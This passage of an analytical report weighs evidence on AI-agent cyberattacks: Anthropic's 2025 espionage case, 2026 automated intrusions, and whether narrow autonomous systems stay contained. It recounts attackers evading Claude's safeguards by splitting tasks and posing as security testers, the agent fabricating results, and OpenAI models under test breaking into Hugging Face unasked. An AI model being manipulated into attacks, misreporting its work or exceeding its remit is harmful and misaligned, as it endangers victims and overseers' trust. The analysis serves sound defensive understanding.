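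This is hard to reconcile with reviews as short as two minutes, which is too little time to verify a long list of stolen credentials. Either the operators did much of their checking outside the reviews that Anthropic timed, in which case the human share of the work was higher than the examples suggest, or they sometimes approved results they had barely examined. The fabrications also make the attack harder to reconstruct, because the agent kept the operation's records and investigators can't assume that a recorded success was real. The handful of intrusions that Anthropic says it validated are therefore much better evidence than the agent's own logs.

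The group relied mainly on common, freely available tools that security professionals use to test networks. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques and that most of the attempts failed. AI did give the group speed and scale, and Graham and Klein both estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

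Defenders already know how to detect ordinary tools, which aids containment and helps explain the failures. But these tools also make containment harder because other groups can get them. A group that wanted to copy the campaign would mainly need a capable model and a framework to run it.

The August extortionist may have hit 17 or more organisations in a month, while GTG-1002, which automated far more of its work, is known to have got into only a handful. The targets were different, and technology companies and government agencies are presumably harder to break into than whatever an opportunistic criminal finds exposed on the internet. Still, the comparison suggests that the degree of autonomy is not a reliable measure of the size of the harm.

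### How the campaign ended

One of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged the activity, and staff began to investigate. Graham testified that this happened within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive action. Over the next ten days the company worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for malicious hacking and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

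At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham replied that a well-resourced group had gone to great lengths to hide its activity. That is a fair explanation, but two weeks is a long time at the speed of these attacks. Anthropic's two examples together take at most ten and a half hours, including the human reviews. The group therefore had time to do all it could against many of its targets before anyone noticed.

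The bans ended the group's known use of Claude, but they could not recover stolen data or remove intruders from a network. Anthropic found signs that the group had already given other teams lasting access to victims' networks. Only the victims could shut those teams out, so notifying them mattered at least as much as banning the accounts.

Anthropic could see the campaign only because Claude runs on servers it controls. Graham made this point to the House Committee on Homeland Security and called it an enormous strategic advantage that Chinese operators had needed an American model. If the group had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used, the first warning would have had to come from a victim.

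### The missing evidence

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account of the campaign. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some called it "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated it.

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, noted in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that defenders therefore could not tell whether they had been victims too. An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, said that hardly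 any of the information was verifiable and that Anthropic's paper "smells like bullshit". A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published technical indicators with its own report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models, which showed that more openness was possible.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. Graham later said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This partly answers the practical objection, since some defenders could search for the group, but everyone outside those agreements has to rely on Anthropic's account.

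Publishing the indicators would not have settled the argument over autonomy. An address or a piece of malicious code can show that a group attacked a network, but not whether a person or an agent chose the next command. Outsiders would need the logs to determine that, and Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked to see them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she wrote on LinkedIn, as CyberScoop reported, that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done, how often people stepped in, or how reliable the results were.

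Anthropic's main evidence that the agent worked independently is the pace of its requests and the large imbalance between the data going into the model and the text coming out. The company takes the imbalance as a sign that the agent was analysing stolen files, not writing explanations for people to read. A person could not have typed several requests per second, but a script could have sent them in a fixed order, and Anthropic says the framework managed the order of the phases. The evidence is therefore strong that the campaign was automated, but weaker on how much the model decided.

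Anthropic also misstated the rate of requests at first. Its web summary of 13 November said thousands of requests per second, and a correction the next day changed this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. The original figure was hundreds of times higher. The mistake looks like careless editing and does not affect the main findings, but Anthropic had offered the request rate as proof.

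### How impressive was it?

Tentler also asked why the models would give these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users get flattery, refusals and nonsense. But the 80 to 90% figure is the AI's share of the work, not its success rate. An agent can do nine-tenths of the work on 30 attempted intrusions and fail at most of them, which is roughly what Anthropic describes. Murray thought the agent's unreliability might explain the low success rate.

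A low success rate matters less when each attempt costs little, because an attacker can make up for poor odds by trying more often, as with the unguided drones in Ukraine. If each of 30 independent attempts has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The 10% is illustrative, and attempts that use the same tools are not fully independent. But one good source inside a government agency may be worth 29 failures to an intelligence service. To judge the agent's performance properly, we would need to know how often human teams succeed against similar targets, and Anthropic offers no such comparison.

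Others accepted the facts but saw little that was new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise told reporters that AI helps a tiny fraction of attackers work faster without fundamentally changing how attacks work, and that defenders may gain more from it. Anthropic agrees that the techniques were common, but concludes that less skilled groups will therefore soon run similar operations. The sceptics described the September 2025 campaign more accurately, but Anthropic's forecast has held up better since, at least according to its own later evidence.

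Anthropic overstated the campaign's autonomy when it called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". By its own account, people had to approve each major escalation. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute was more accurate in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), saying that "human orchestration still anchors key elements". Klein acknowledged to CyberScoop that the operation still needed a human operator and was not fully automatic. The evidence fits the label "partially autonomous", used in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

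Some people made the attack sound larger than Anthropic did. CyberScoop reported in its opening paragraph that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that is the number of targets. Magaziner described the campaign as an attack on the United States, but Graham's written testimony mentions only foreign governments and global companies.

### Anthropic's interest, and China's

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have interests here. A frightening account of what Claude can do also advertises Claude, and the company recommends buying AI for defence. Graham used the case in Congress to argue against relaxing American limits on selling advanced chips to China, and those limits also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The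 Stack recalled that in 2024 a senior Anthropic security official had praised a model for finding a software flaw that the model appeared to have invented.

LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was releasing open models. Anthropic admitted that spies had used its product to break into government agencies and that its safeguards had failed to prevent this. It also disclosed that its model had fabricated results, which critics then quoted against the company. A company making up a story to sell its model would probably have left these details out. It is reasonable to believe that the campaign happened broadly as Anthropic describes, and to treat the percentages as rough estimates by an interested party.

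Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for attributing the campaign to China, and Klein said he could not disclose everything. Anthropic cites the group's infrastructure, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that would interest Chinese intelligence. The operators also kept office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since other countries share the time zone and a careful impostor could keep the same schedule. Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence".

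Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, when they could build their own in private. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the alternatives, as Graham told Congress. The attack worked the same way under either explanation, and its division of labour between people and AI would be just as significant if the group came from another country.

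### Later accounts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by international experts published in February 2026, attributed the 80 to 90% figure to a single developer and noted that nobody had yet reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. Reports of intrusions with no person in the loop came later that year.

Anthropic published more detail in June in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared GTG-1002 with other accounts the company had banned, 832 in all. Using a standard catalogue of hacking methods, the paper recorded 30 techniques for GTG-1002 and a median of 16 per account, but dozens of actors rated as medium risk had a similar range to GTG-1002. The group got the highest possible risk score, 100, because it had connected its techniques so that an AI agent could carry them out in sequence. The score is Anthropic's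 own and counts the model's contribution as part of the risk, so it is not independent evidence of how much damage the group did. The paper also specified that the victims included critical infrastructure as well as government bodies, which the original report had not made clear.

By September 2026, Anthropic had changed what evidence it published. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise for some newer campaigns, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that security experts had largely applauded it. That answers the critics for those campaigns but not for GTG-1002. The company now calls GTG-1002 a "suspected" state-sponsored operation, which is more cautious than the "high confidence" it expressed in 2025. It was less cautious about whether others would copy the method, writing that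 the operating model it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it had investigated since, from state services to individuals working alone.

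## Automated intrusions in 2026

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, an AI agent found software flaws and people decided whether to use them. During 2026, Google, Microsoft and the Swiss government reported intrusions in which software seems to have made some or all of those decisions. The intruders stole credentials and personal data, but nobody has reported that they shut down an essential service for long. The reports give better evidence of the attacks' speed than of how little the human attackers did.

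### Mostly an assistant until spring

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described most attackers as using AI much as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. One exception was a group with suspected links to China that had run agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose for themselves which hacking tool to use next.

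The report also described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that breaks in through a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to attack many users of a popular system administration tool at once. Google warned the tool's maker beforehand, which may have prevented the attack.

Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity rating that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot for the code. Either way, people chose what to attack and when.

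### Credential theft in under six hours

The next edition, which Google Threat Intelligence Group published on 8 September, described a campaign that required much less from its operator. An attacker, probably after money, broke into one organisation's cloud servers and used them to attack others. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and yielded thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

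The attacker supplied an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instruction files for the agents. The agents then scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials, fixed problems as they came up and kept changing the addresses they worked from. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the agents fixed problems and changed addresses without an operator, and that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

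It is less clear who carried out the first break-in. ITPro's opening sentence attributes it to the agents, but the rest of the article and SiliconANGLE report that the attacker got in first and then set up the agents. That order is more plausible, since the agents ran on the servers that the attacker had broken into. The instruction files were also "preconfigured", so somebody had probably written them before the six hours began, just as people had done part of the work in advance in the 2025 campaign.

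Nobody could have approved each theft. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. At that rate, reviewing "thousands" of credentials, meaning at least 2,000, would take at least 11 hours. The attacker probably approved the campaign once, at the start, and then at most watched it.

Neither article names a victim or gives the number of organisations that lost credentials. The final damage is also uncertain because it depends on whether anyone uses or sells the stolen passwords. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, was more worried about the pace, and expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to". Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect the 2025 campaign. The 2026 attack ended on its first day, so a defender who took that long to detect it would have found only traces.

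### exploit_agent

On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another edition, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Google's analysts believe they have found the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish without human involvement, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

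Google calls the system exploit_agent. When a software maker publishes a security fix, anyone can compare the new version with the old one and get a good idea of what was wrong. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand. exploit_agent uses several AI agents to do it continuously for widely used software, then attacks machines whose owners have not yet updated. Some of its language models are commercial and others run on the attackers' own machines.

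Its advantage is speed. Suppose that half of the servers still needing a particular fix install it each week. An attacker who takes three weeks to write an exploit finds 12.5% of the servers still vulnerable, but one who takes a day finds 91% vulnerable, because their owners have had less time to install the fix.

Removing human decisions from an attack also removes a limit on the number of victims. An operator who made five decisions per target, roughly as in the 2025 campaign, and spent five minutes on each could handle about 19 targets in an eight-hour day. If a system needs no human decisions, the number of machines it can attack is limited by how much computing its owners can pay for.

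Google found victims' data on a server the attackers used, and the data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The group has not been linked to any state. Google describes it as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code. One is an instruction to enter the access keys for "auto-exploitation" in a configuration file and not in a chat. This sounds like a chatbot's advice to the person it was writing for, so AI may have helped build the system as well. Otto doesn't say how many websites the attackers broke into or what they did with the stolen data.

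The accounts also differ on how much humans were involved. Otto reports that no human was in the loop at any stage. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, writes that the system can link its operations with "limited" human intervention, and that the traces only suggest French targets. Otto's headline is broader than the sentence he quotes from Google, which says that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". An intrusion normally continues after the break-in, and for that stage Google's investigators found scripts, including one that explored the victim's network and one that deleted backdoors left by rival hackers. Either an agent or a person could have run those scripts.

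People certainly built exploit_agent, gave it access to models and started it, but most likely nobody approved the individual break-ins. It is harder to tell whether somebody picked the French websites or the software attacked them because they hadn't been updated. If somebody picked them, the case resembles the Russian drone that flew to a petrol station chosen in advance. Otherwise, it is closer to the drones near Bakhmut, which reportedly attacked whatever they found.

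Google's evidence is still better in one respect than Anthropic's was in 2025, because Google had the attackers' code and data stolen from their victims. The code shows what the system could do and the data shows that somebody broke in, but only a log connecting the two would prove that exploit_agent stole this data without anyone's approval. Google also sells security services, which gives it a commercial interest in alarming findings, but that alone is no reason to think it fabricated the server.

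The same report also describes cases with less complete automation. Google saw attackers use freely available hacking agents against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. It also saw a group linked to China building its own framework, probably for espionage. Google thinks it "highly likely" that such campaigns will continue, because the frameworks are easy to get and extend.

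In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike exploit_agent, which someone had set to work, they did this without being asked.

### The Swiss attacks

Eight days after Google's report, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. The NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* says the agents had got into the victims' systems in every case known by then. Two days later, NCSC director Florian Schütz gave the figures most often repeated since: five attacks, of which four succeeded. Three of the five were on operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded.

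Later counts look very different.

| Date | Attacks reported | Successful | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Not stated | All | Companies and critical infrastructure |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 | Companies and critical infrastructure |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 | Institutions in four sectors |
| 7 December | 12 | 4, including a paid test | Critical infrastructure only |

The number of successful attacks cannot really have fallen from four to three in a week. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized companies were among the first five victims. The December counts seem to leave such companies out. Both counts include the same ten attacks, and Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) describes its twelve reports as concerning critical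 infrastructure. One of the twelve was a harmless attack by researchers whom a postal-sector organisation had paid to look for weaknesses.

The fairest comparison is therefore between attacks on critical infrastructure. By 26 November three had been reported, two of them successful. By 2 December the total was ten, with three successful. If the first three are among the ten, only one of the next seven succeeded. Changes in reporting may explain the drop, since the agents probably didn't get worse in a week. An organisation with intruders in its network has reason to call the authorities, while one that has blocked an attack may never learn that an AI agent was behind it, so the first reports would come mostly from victims. Once the agency had published its warning and shared technical indicators, other organisations knew what to look for and could report failed attempts too. For the same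 reason, the early success rate of 80% is weak evidence of how good the agents are.

Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) reports that six of the ten attacks were on cantonal authorities, and one of those six succeeded. The attackers also got into an IT service provider and an educational institution, but failed against two financial firms. The agency names no victims. The University of Lugano, however, announced that attackers had taken data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operational director, Alan Valnegri, fears identity theft most, because someone with this data could apply to a bank, an insurer or a public office in another person's name.

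Nobody has said what the attackers themselves did. The agency says in general terms that the tools search for weaknesses, choose how to attack, evaluate the results and plan the next step. It says that the attackers worked "with the assistance of" an agent, which could mean anything from giving it constant instructions to giving it a list of addresses and leaving it to run. Valnegri inferred an automated attack from the university's logs, which showed the intruder opening all the files at the same time. That rules out someone clicking through folders, but an ordinary script can also open files in parallel, so the logs are weak evidence that an AI made the decisions.

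The harm was limited, with no major disruption as of 26 November. Schütz has said he doesn't expect an "apocalypse" of attacks, though they are getting faster and more intense. Raphael Reischuk, a co-founder of Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, expects a bigger wave and thinks companies underestimate the risk. The two views are compatible, since a wave could be much bigger than twelve attacks without being close to an apocalypse.

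The agency says the number of AI hacking agents accessible on the internet has almost doubled since October. As The Hacker News points out, this figure counts tools, not attacks or victims, though Inside IT put it under a heading about a doubling of attacks. Many people use the same tools to test their own networks, so the increase doesn't show that twice as many criminals have them.

Other countries reported similar intrusions. Italy's national response team said that in cases it had observed directly, AI agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's cybersecurity agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which temporarily took internet services offline. It found that the agents exploited old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and badly configured systems. Many organisations leave such weaknesses open, but known remedies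 should work. The Swiss agency now advises companies to install critical updates within 24 hours, which would stop a system like exploit_agent only if it needs more than a day to produce a working attack.

### Three servers in thirteen minutes

The most precise timings come from Microsoft. Maniath and Jasmin (2026), in *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems*, describe an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft does not name. The servers ran Linux, a free operating system that is widespread in critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*).

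About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the intruders were searching the provider's subscriber records, including names, addresses, telephone numbers and equipment details. Within 13 minutes they had planted web shells, small programs for controlling a server over the web, on three more servers. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the intruders built another route within minutes. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that much of this happened in parallel, so the intruders were stealing data while they spread to other machines.

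The 13 minutes are counted from the first command that investigators could recover, so they measure how long defenders had to react after the break-in. They exclude any preparation, and the intruders may have studied the provider for days beforehand. The victim would have needed to notice the intrusion, understand it and disconnect the servers within those 13 minutes. An operator in the 2025 campaign could spend almost as long on a single review.

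Microsoft linked the attack to AI because the hacked machines contacted a server hosting a control panel for CyberStrikeAI, a platform that uses AI agents to test networks with their owners' permission. The panel shows that the intruders had the tool, but Microsoft acknowledges that it "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the attackers divided the work with the AI. After each failure, the intruders quickly changed an account, a tool or a route and tried again. Good human hackers do the same, but few could do it this fast on several tasks at once. The most likely explanation is that agents carried out most of the steps, while a person may have chosen the provider, set the goal and followed along.

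This case was reported after exploit_agent, but its operator may have done more than exploit_agent's, so it does not fit well with the idea that the human role shrinks with every report. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft stops short of calling it fully autonomous. The attacks of 2026 all clearly moved too fast for people to approve each step. Whether people approved anything after the start varies by case, and nobody outside the attackers' circle seems to know whether they did in the Swiss attacks or this one.

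Microsoft saw the same habits in seven other intrusions, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator, a retailer and two universities. Similar habits are weaker evidence than a control panel, since different attackers can use the same tool and one attacker can change tools. The intruders at the internet provider read customers' personal details, but neither The Hacker News nor ThreatRoundup gives the number of customers affected or mentions an interruption of service.

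ThreatBook, a security company that had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued it in late November because criminals were abusing it. This came too late to affect the attackers in Microsoft's report, who over the previous month had replaced their CyberStrikeAI panel with a modified version of ARTEX, another hacking agent, which they renamed Hounded. Withdrawing an open-source program also doesn't delete the copies that people already have.

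### Counting zero-days

People sometimes treat Google's zero-day figures as a measure of AI's effect on hacking. In 2025, attackers used an average of eight zero-days a month that Google knew of. The figure was 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August.

That is a large increase, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. But they aren't independent, since one group may use several in the same campaign, so extreme months are more common than this calculation suggests. The count also includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so better detection would raise it even if attackers did nothing new.

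More importantly, the count doesn't show how many of these zero-days were due to AI. In May, Google judged from the code's style that one exploit was, but attackers can remove the explanatory notes that pointed to AI. The exploit_agent attack, the most automated that Google has described, wouldn't raise the count however many victims it had, because it targets flaws that already have a fix and so are no longer zero-days.

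### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, released fixes for two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Attackers could then try to turn the fixes into working attacks, as exploit_agent does, before website owners installed them. This was close to a natural test of what AI does with a newly published flaw.

Hundreds of supposed exploits for the two flaws appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. This fits Anthropic's finding that its model reported successes it had not achieved. Otto, writing almost four weeks after the fixes, mentions no mass exploitation of the flaws.

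This counts against the most alarming forecasts, but not decisively. One working exploit is enough, and once somebody publishes it, others can copy it. A system that tests its own attacks would also discard the failures that people posted online. Website owners may have installed these fixes sooner than they would for a less publicized flaw.

The security company Palo Alto Networks retracted the most serious claim about what followed. Its research team, Unit 42, had reported that attackers used the PHP flaws against a European government body and reached password data and login secrets within two hours. The team also saw signs of an AI agent in the commands, which produced output in a form that a model could easily read. According to the retraction, carried in The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), researchers had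 seen a real attack on a body that ran a vulnerable PHP application, but could not confirm that the intruders got in through these flaws.

The retraction concerns only whether the break-in began with the PHP flaws. If Unit 42's other findings are right, an attacker using an AI agent still obtained a European government body's login secrets within two hours. The evidence that the attacker used an agent is moderate, because programmers also format output for ordinary scripts to read.

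A second report, from the security firm CYFIRMA, concerns preparation more than damage. It describes a campaign, which CYFIRMA links to North Korea with moderate confidence, that was slowly scanning 216 servers whose owners had not fully fixed the flaws. The servers belonged to governments, banks, airports and manufacturers, among others. The attackers scanned from 21 hijacked machines and abandoned one at the first sign that somebody had blocked it. Alarms that react to a burst of traffic would be useful against the noisy agents in Google's report, but they are unlikely to catch scanning this slow.

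## Which cases are narrow autonomy, and how strongly each bears on the claim

To test the claim that narrow autonomy is contained, a case must involve a system that was both narrow and autonomous. Of the cases since 2022, only the drones clearly meet both conditions, and some do so only for the last seconds of a flight.

### Rating the cases

The table uses Aguirre's three properties. His tiers measure intelligence at the tasks a system does best, which overrates drones. His essay lists drone racing among the contests in which AI is already superhuman, but a drone that flies superbly may still be unable to tell a soldier from a farmer. The last column uses a better standard from the appendix on liability, under which a system is "weak" if it falls roughly below human experts at the tasks it is intended for.

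| Case | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with terminal guidance | Partial: they fly the last stretch alone, at a target a person marked | Low: they follow an object and hit it | Mixed: better than a pilot whose link fails, worse than a skilled pilot with a clear picture |
| Drones that choose their own targets | High: nobody can watch or stop the attack | Low: they look for a few kinds of object | Below expert: good pilots see targets that the software misses |
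| The Gospel and Lavender | Low: they propose, and people decide on each strike | Low: they list buildings and rank people | Much faster than analysts, but nobody has shown that they are as accurate |
| The 2025 espionage campaign | High within a phase, with people approving the major steps | High: Claude is a general-purpose model | Mixed: it did the work of about ten people and invented some of its results |
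| exploit_agent | High: probably nobody approved individual break-ins | Disputed: general models doing one job | High for speed, though it attacks flaws that already have a fix |

The Swiss attacks and the intrusion at the internet provider would get ratings similar to exploit_agent's, with more doubt about autonomy.

No row describes a narrow system that works alone and outperforms experts at its job. A clear test would need a system such as a drone that recognises fighters better than any officer can and hunts them by itself for months. Its greater skill could make it safer, because it would misidentify fewer people, or more dangerous, because an army that trusts its drones will send out more of them and check them less. Nothing since 2022 shows which effect would be larger.

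The ratings also show a weakness in sorting systems by how many strong properties they have. The Future of Life Institute gives AlphaFold a score of one, for intelligence. Lavender would also score one if it matched expert analysts, but zero if it were less accurate, and the Institute's scheme leaves systems that score zero unregulated. On the count alone, a program that ranks 2.3 million people as possible targets could escape all obligations because it is less accurate than expert analysts.

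### Are the cyberattacks evidence about narrow AI?

A defender of the claim can say that the attackers in the cyber cases used general-purpose language models, so the attacks are a reason to restrict general systems and not evidence against narrow ones. A critic can reply that no event could ever count against the claim if every harmful system is judged afterwards not to have been narrow. Both points are fair. The defender's applies if "narrow" was defined before the attack, and otherwise the critic's does.

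Aguirre's definition predates the discovery of the 2025 campaign, so someone who uses it to defend the claim is not changing the definition after the fact. He published his essay in March 2025, six months before Anthropic detected the attackers, and already listed Claude among general-purpose systems. In a footnote, he also rejects the idea that language models are narrow because they only learn to predict words. Predicting text well takes many different abilities, so the training produces a surprisingly general system.

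exploit_agent is a harder case. Its makers built it for one job, so a definition based on purpose makes it narrow, but the models inside it can do a great deal else. The 2025 campaign had some of the same ambiguity. According to Anthropic, the attackers split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing defences. The copies of Claude doing those tasks did not have the wider context. Judged only by what it was asked to do, each copy was doing narrow work.

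Aguirre's essay provides most of a rule for deciding which systems are narrow. His liability exemption for narrow AI covers systems that developers specifically designed *and trained* for a fixed and quite limited scope. Nobody trained the models in exploit_agent only to write exploits. He also says that narrow AI needs retraining before it can do a new task, which suggests a test. The tester changes only the trained model's instructions and asks it to do unrelated jobs, such as drafting a contract or planning a delivery route. If it can, the system is general, whatever its owner uses it for. A Hornet's guidance software and Lavender would fail at both jobs, so they count as narrow. The commercial models in exploit_agent would manage both.

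The people who apply the test would have to agree on the tasks and the pass mark before the next attack. A criterion such as "passes at least three of these ten tasks" leaves much less room for argument than "general". *Position* (2023), a paper that proposes levels of progress towards AGI, likewise argues that researchers should quantify performance, generality and autonomy, partly to give regulators clear criteria.

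Such a rule would also constrain anyone defending the claim. They would have to count it as a failure of narrow AI if a small model trained only to break into networks shut down a country's hospitals. They would also lose some favourable evidence, since a customer service bot that runs on a general model could no longer count as a harmless narrow system. With fewer deployments in the record, the absence of a catastrophe would be weaker evidence for the claim.

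The campaign may also count against the two-property claim in a second way. The claim covers any system that lacks one of the three properties, even if the missing one is autonomy. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute classed OpenAI's o3 model as strong in generality and intelligence but not in autonomy. If Claude belonged in the same group, the attackers took a model that counts as safe under the claim and added autonomy with a framework of ordinary code. Aguirre's definition closes this gap by counting a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so, but the Institute's nearly identical definition omits those words. In this campaign the autonomy probably came with the product, since the attackers used Claude Code, which was already an agent. The objection would still apply to a model that only answers questions until a criminal connects it to tools.

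### Do the deaths in Gaza count?

The dispute over Gaza is different because everyone can agree that Lavender is narrow. Critics can cite the deaths that followed from its lists as evidence against narrow AI, while defenders can respond that officers chose to act on the lists and commanders decided how many civilians could die in each strike.

The defender is right that Lavender is poor evidence about autonomy, because it had so little. But if any human choice is enough to excuse the software, no weapon that people launch could count against the claim. People also chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Smith in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, even the drones in the test near Bakhmut searched inside a defined area, and somebody must have defined it.

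Aguirre gives the defender little support here. In his chapter on Keep The Future Human, he counts "inappropriate automation" among the risks of the tools he wants to keep, and gives life-and-death decisions as an example. He regards the risk as manageable and wants existing law applied and extended to deal with it.

To settle the dispute, both sides would first have to agree on what counts as a human decision about a particular target, which would leave them disagreeing only about what happened. They could, for example, count a death against the software if the program picked the target and nobody properly reviewed the choice. A proper review would require someone who could see the underlying evidence and had the time and authority to reject the target. The 20-second check that the officers describe, which confirmed only that the target was male, would not qualify, so deaths caused by wrong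 names would count. Almost no deaths would count if, as the army says, analysts examined each target independently.

They would also need a rule for deciding how many of the deaths to attribute to the software. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 strikes on houses, a perfect list would have prevented only about 11% of the civilian deaths. A critic could argue for attributing a larger share to the software, since officers could not have found so many junior militants at home without it. That is reasonable if the critic applies the same rule everywhere, which would mean also attributing every death at a correctly chosen target to a drone's navigation software.

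### How much one case should change the odds

Even a case that clearly belongs to the class may be weak evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strong it is. It is the probability of seeing something if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if true) / P(observation if false)

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose someone starts at even odds, or 50%, that narrow autonomous weapons are contained. All the probabilities below are assumptions chosen to show the method.

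The observation that no drone caused harm beyond the reach of its warhead barely supports the claim. It is almost certain whether the claim is true (say 0.99) or false (say 0.97), because a small warhead can't destroy a town however badly the software behaves. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.97, or 1.02, which raises the claim's probability from 50% to 50.5%.

This update can't be repeated for every flight, because the flights are not independent evidence. The same small warhead explains why each one ends in a small explosion, so after the first few, another such flight adds almost nothing. If the flights were independent, a hundred of them would raise the probability to 88%, and the 10,000 Hornets that Ukraine reportedly used in three months would make the claim practically certain.

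A single case of a drone killing civilians whom it selected itself would outweigh a very large number of uneventful flights. This could happen once even if such weapons are generally contained, with a probability of, say, 0.1. If they are not contained, it is more likely but still not certain within a few years, say 0.4. The ratio is 0.25, which lowers the probability of containment from 50% to 20%.

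The deaths in Zaporizhzhia come closest to such an event but match the description only partly, because people chose the petrol station and the software selected at most a tank. The two probabilities should therefore be closer together. If they are 0.3 and 0.4, the probability falls only to 43%.

The Bakhmut test would be even weaker evidence that the software is dangerous in itself, because the drones reportedly did what their operators wanted. It is much stronger evidence about whether humans still approve targets. If the account is true, at least one army has already sent out drones with nobody approving the targets, however many other flights were supervised.

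### Doubtful reports and repeated ones

So far the observation has been an event, but outsiders usually have only a report of one. If such reports would appear even when nothing happened, they are weaker evidence. Suppose that a killing of this kind, if it happens, has an 80% chance of being reported, and that a false report appears 20% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio for the report is then:

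(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.26 / 0.44 = 0.59

The table shows how the effect shrinks as false reports become more likely.

| Chance of a false report if nothing happened | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 26% |
| 20% | 0.59 | 37% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 50% |

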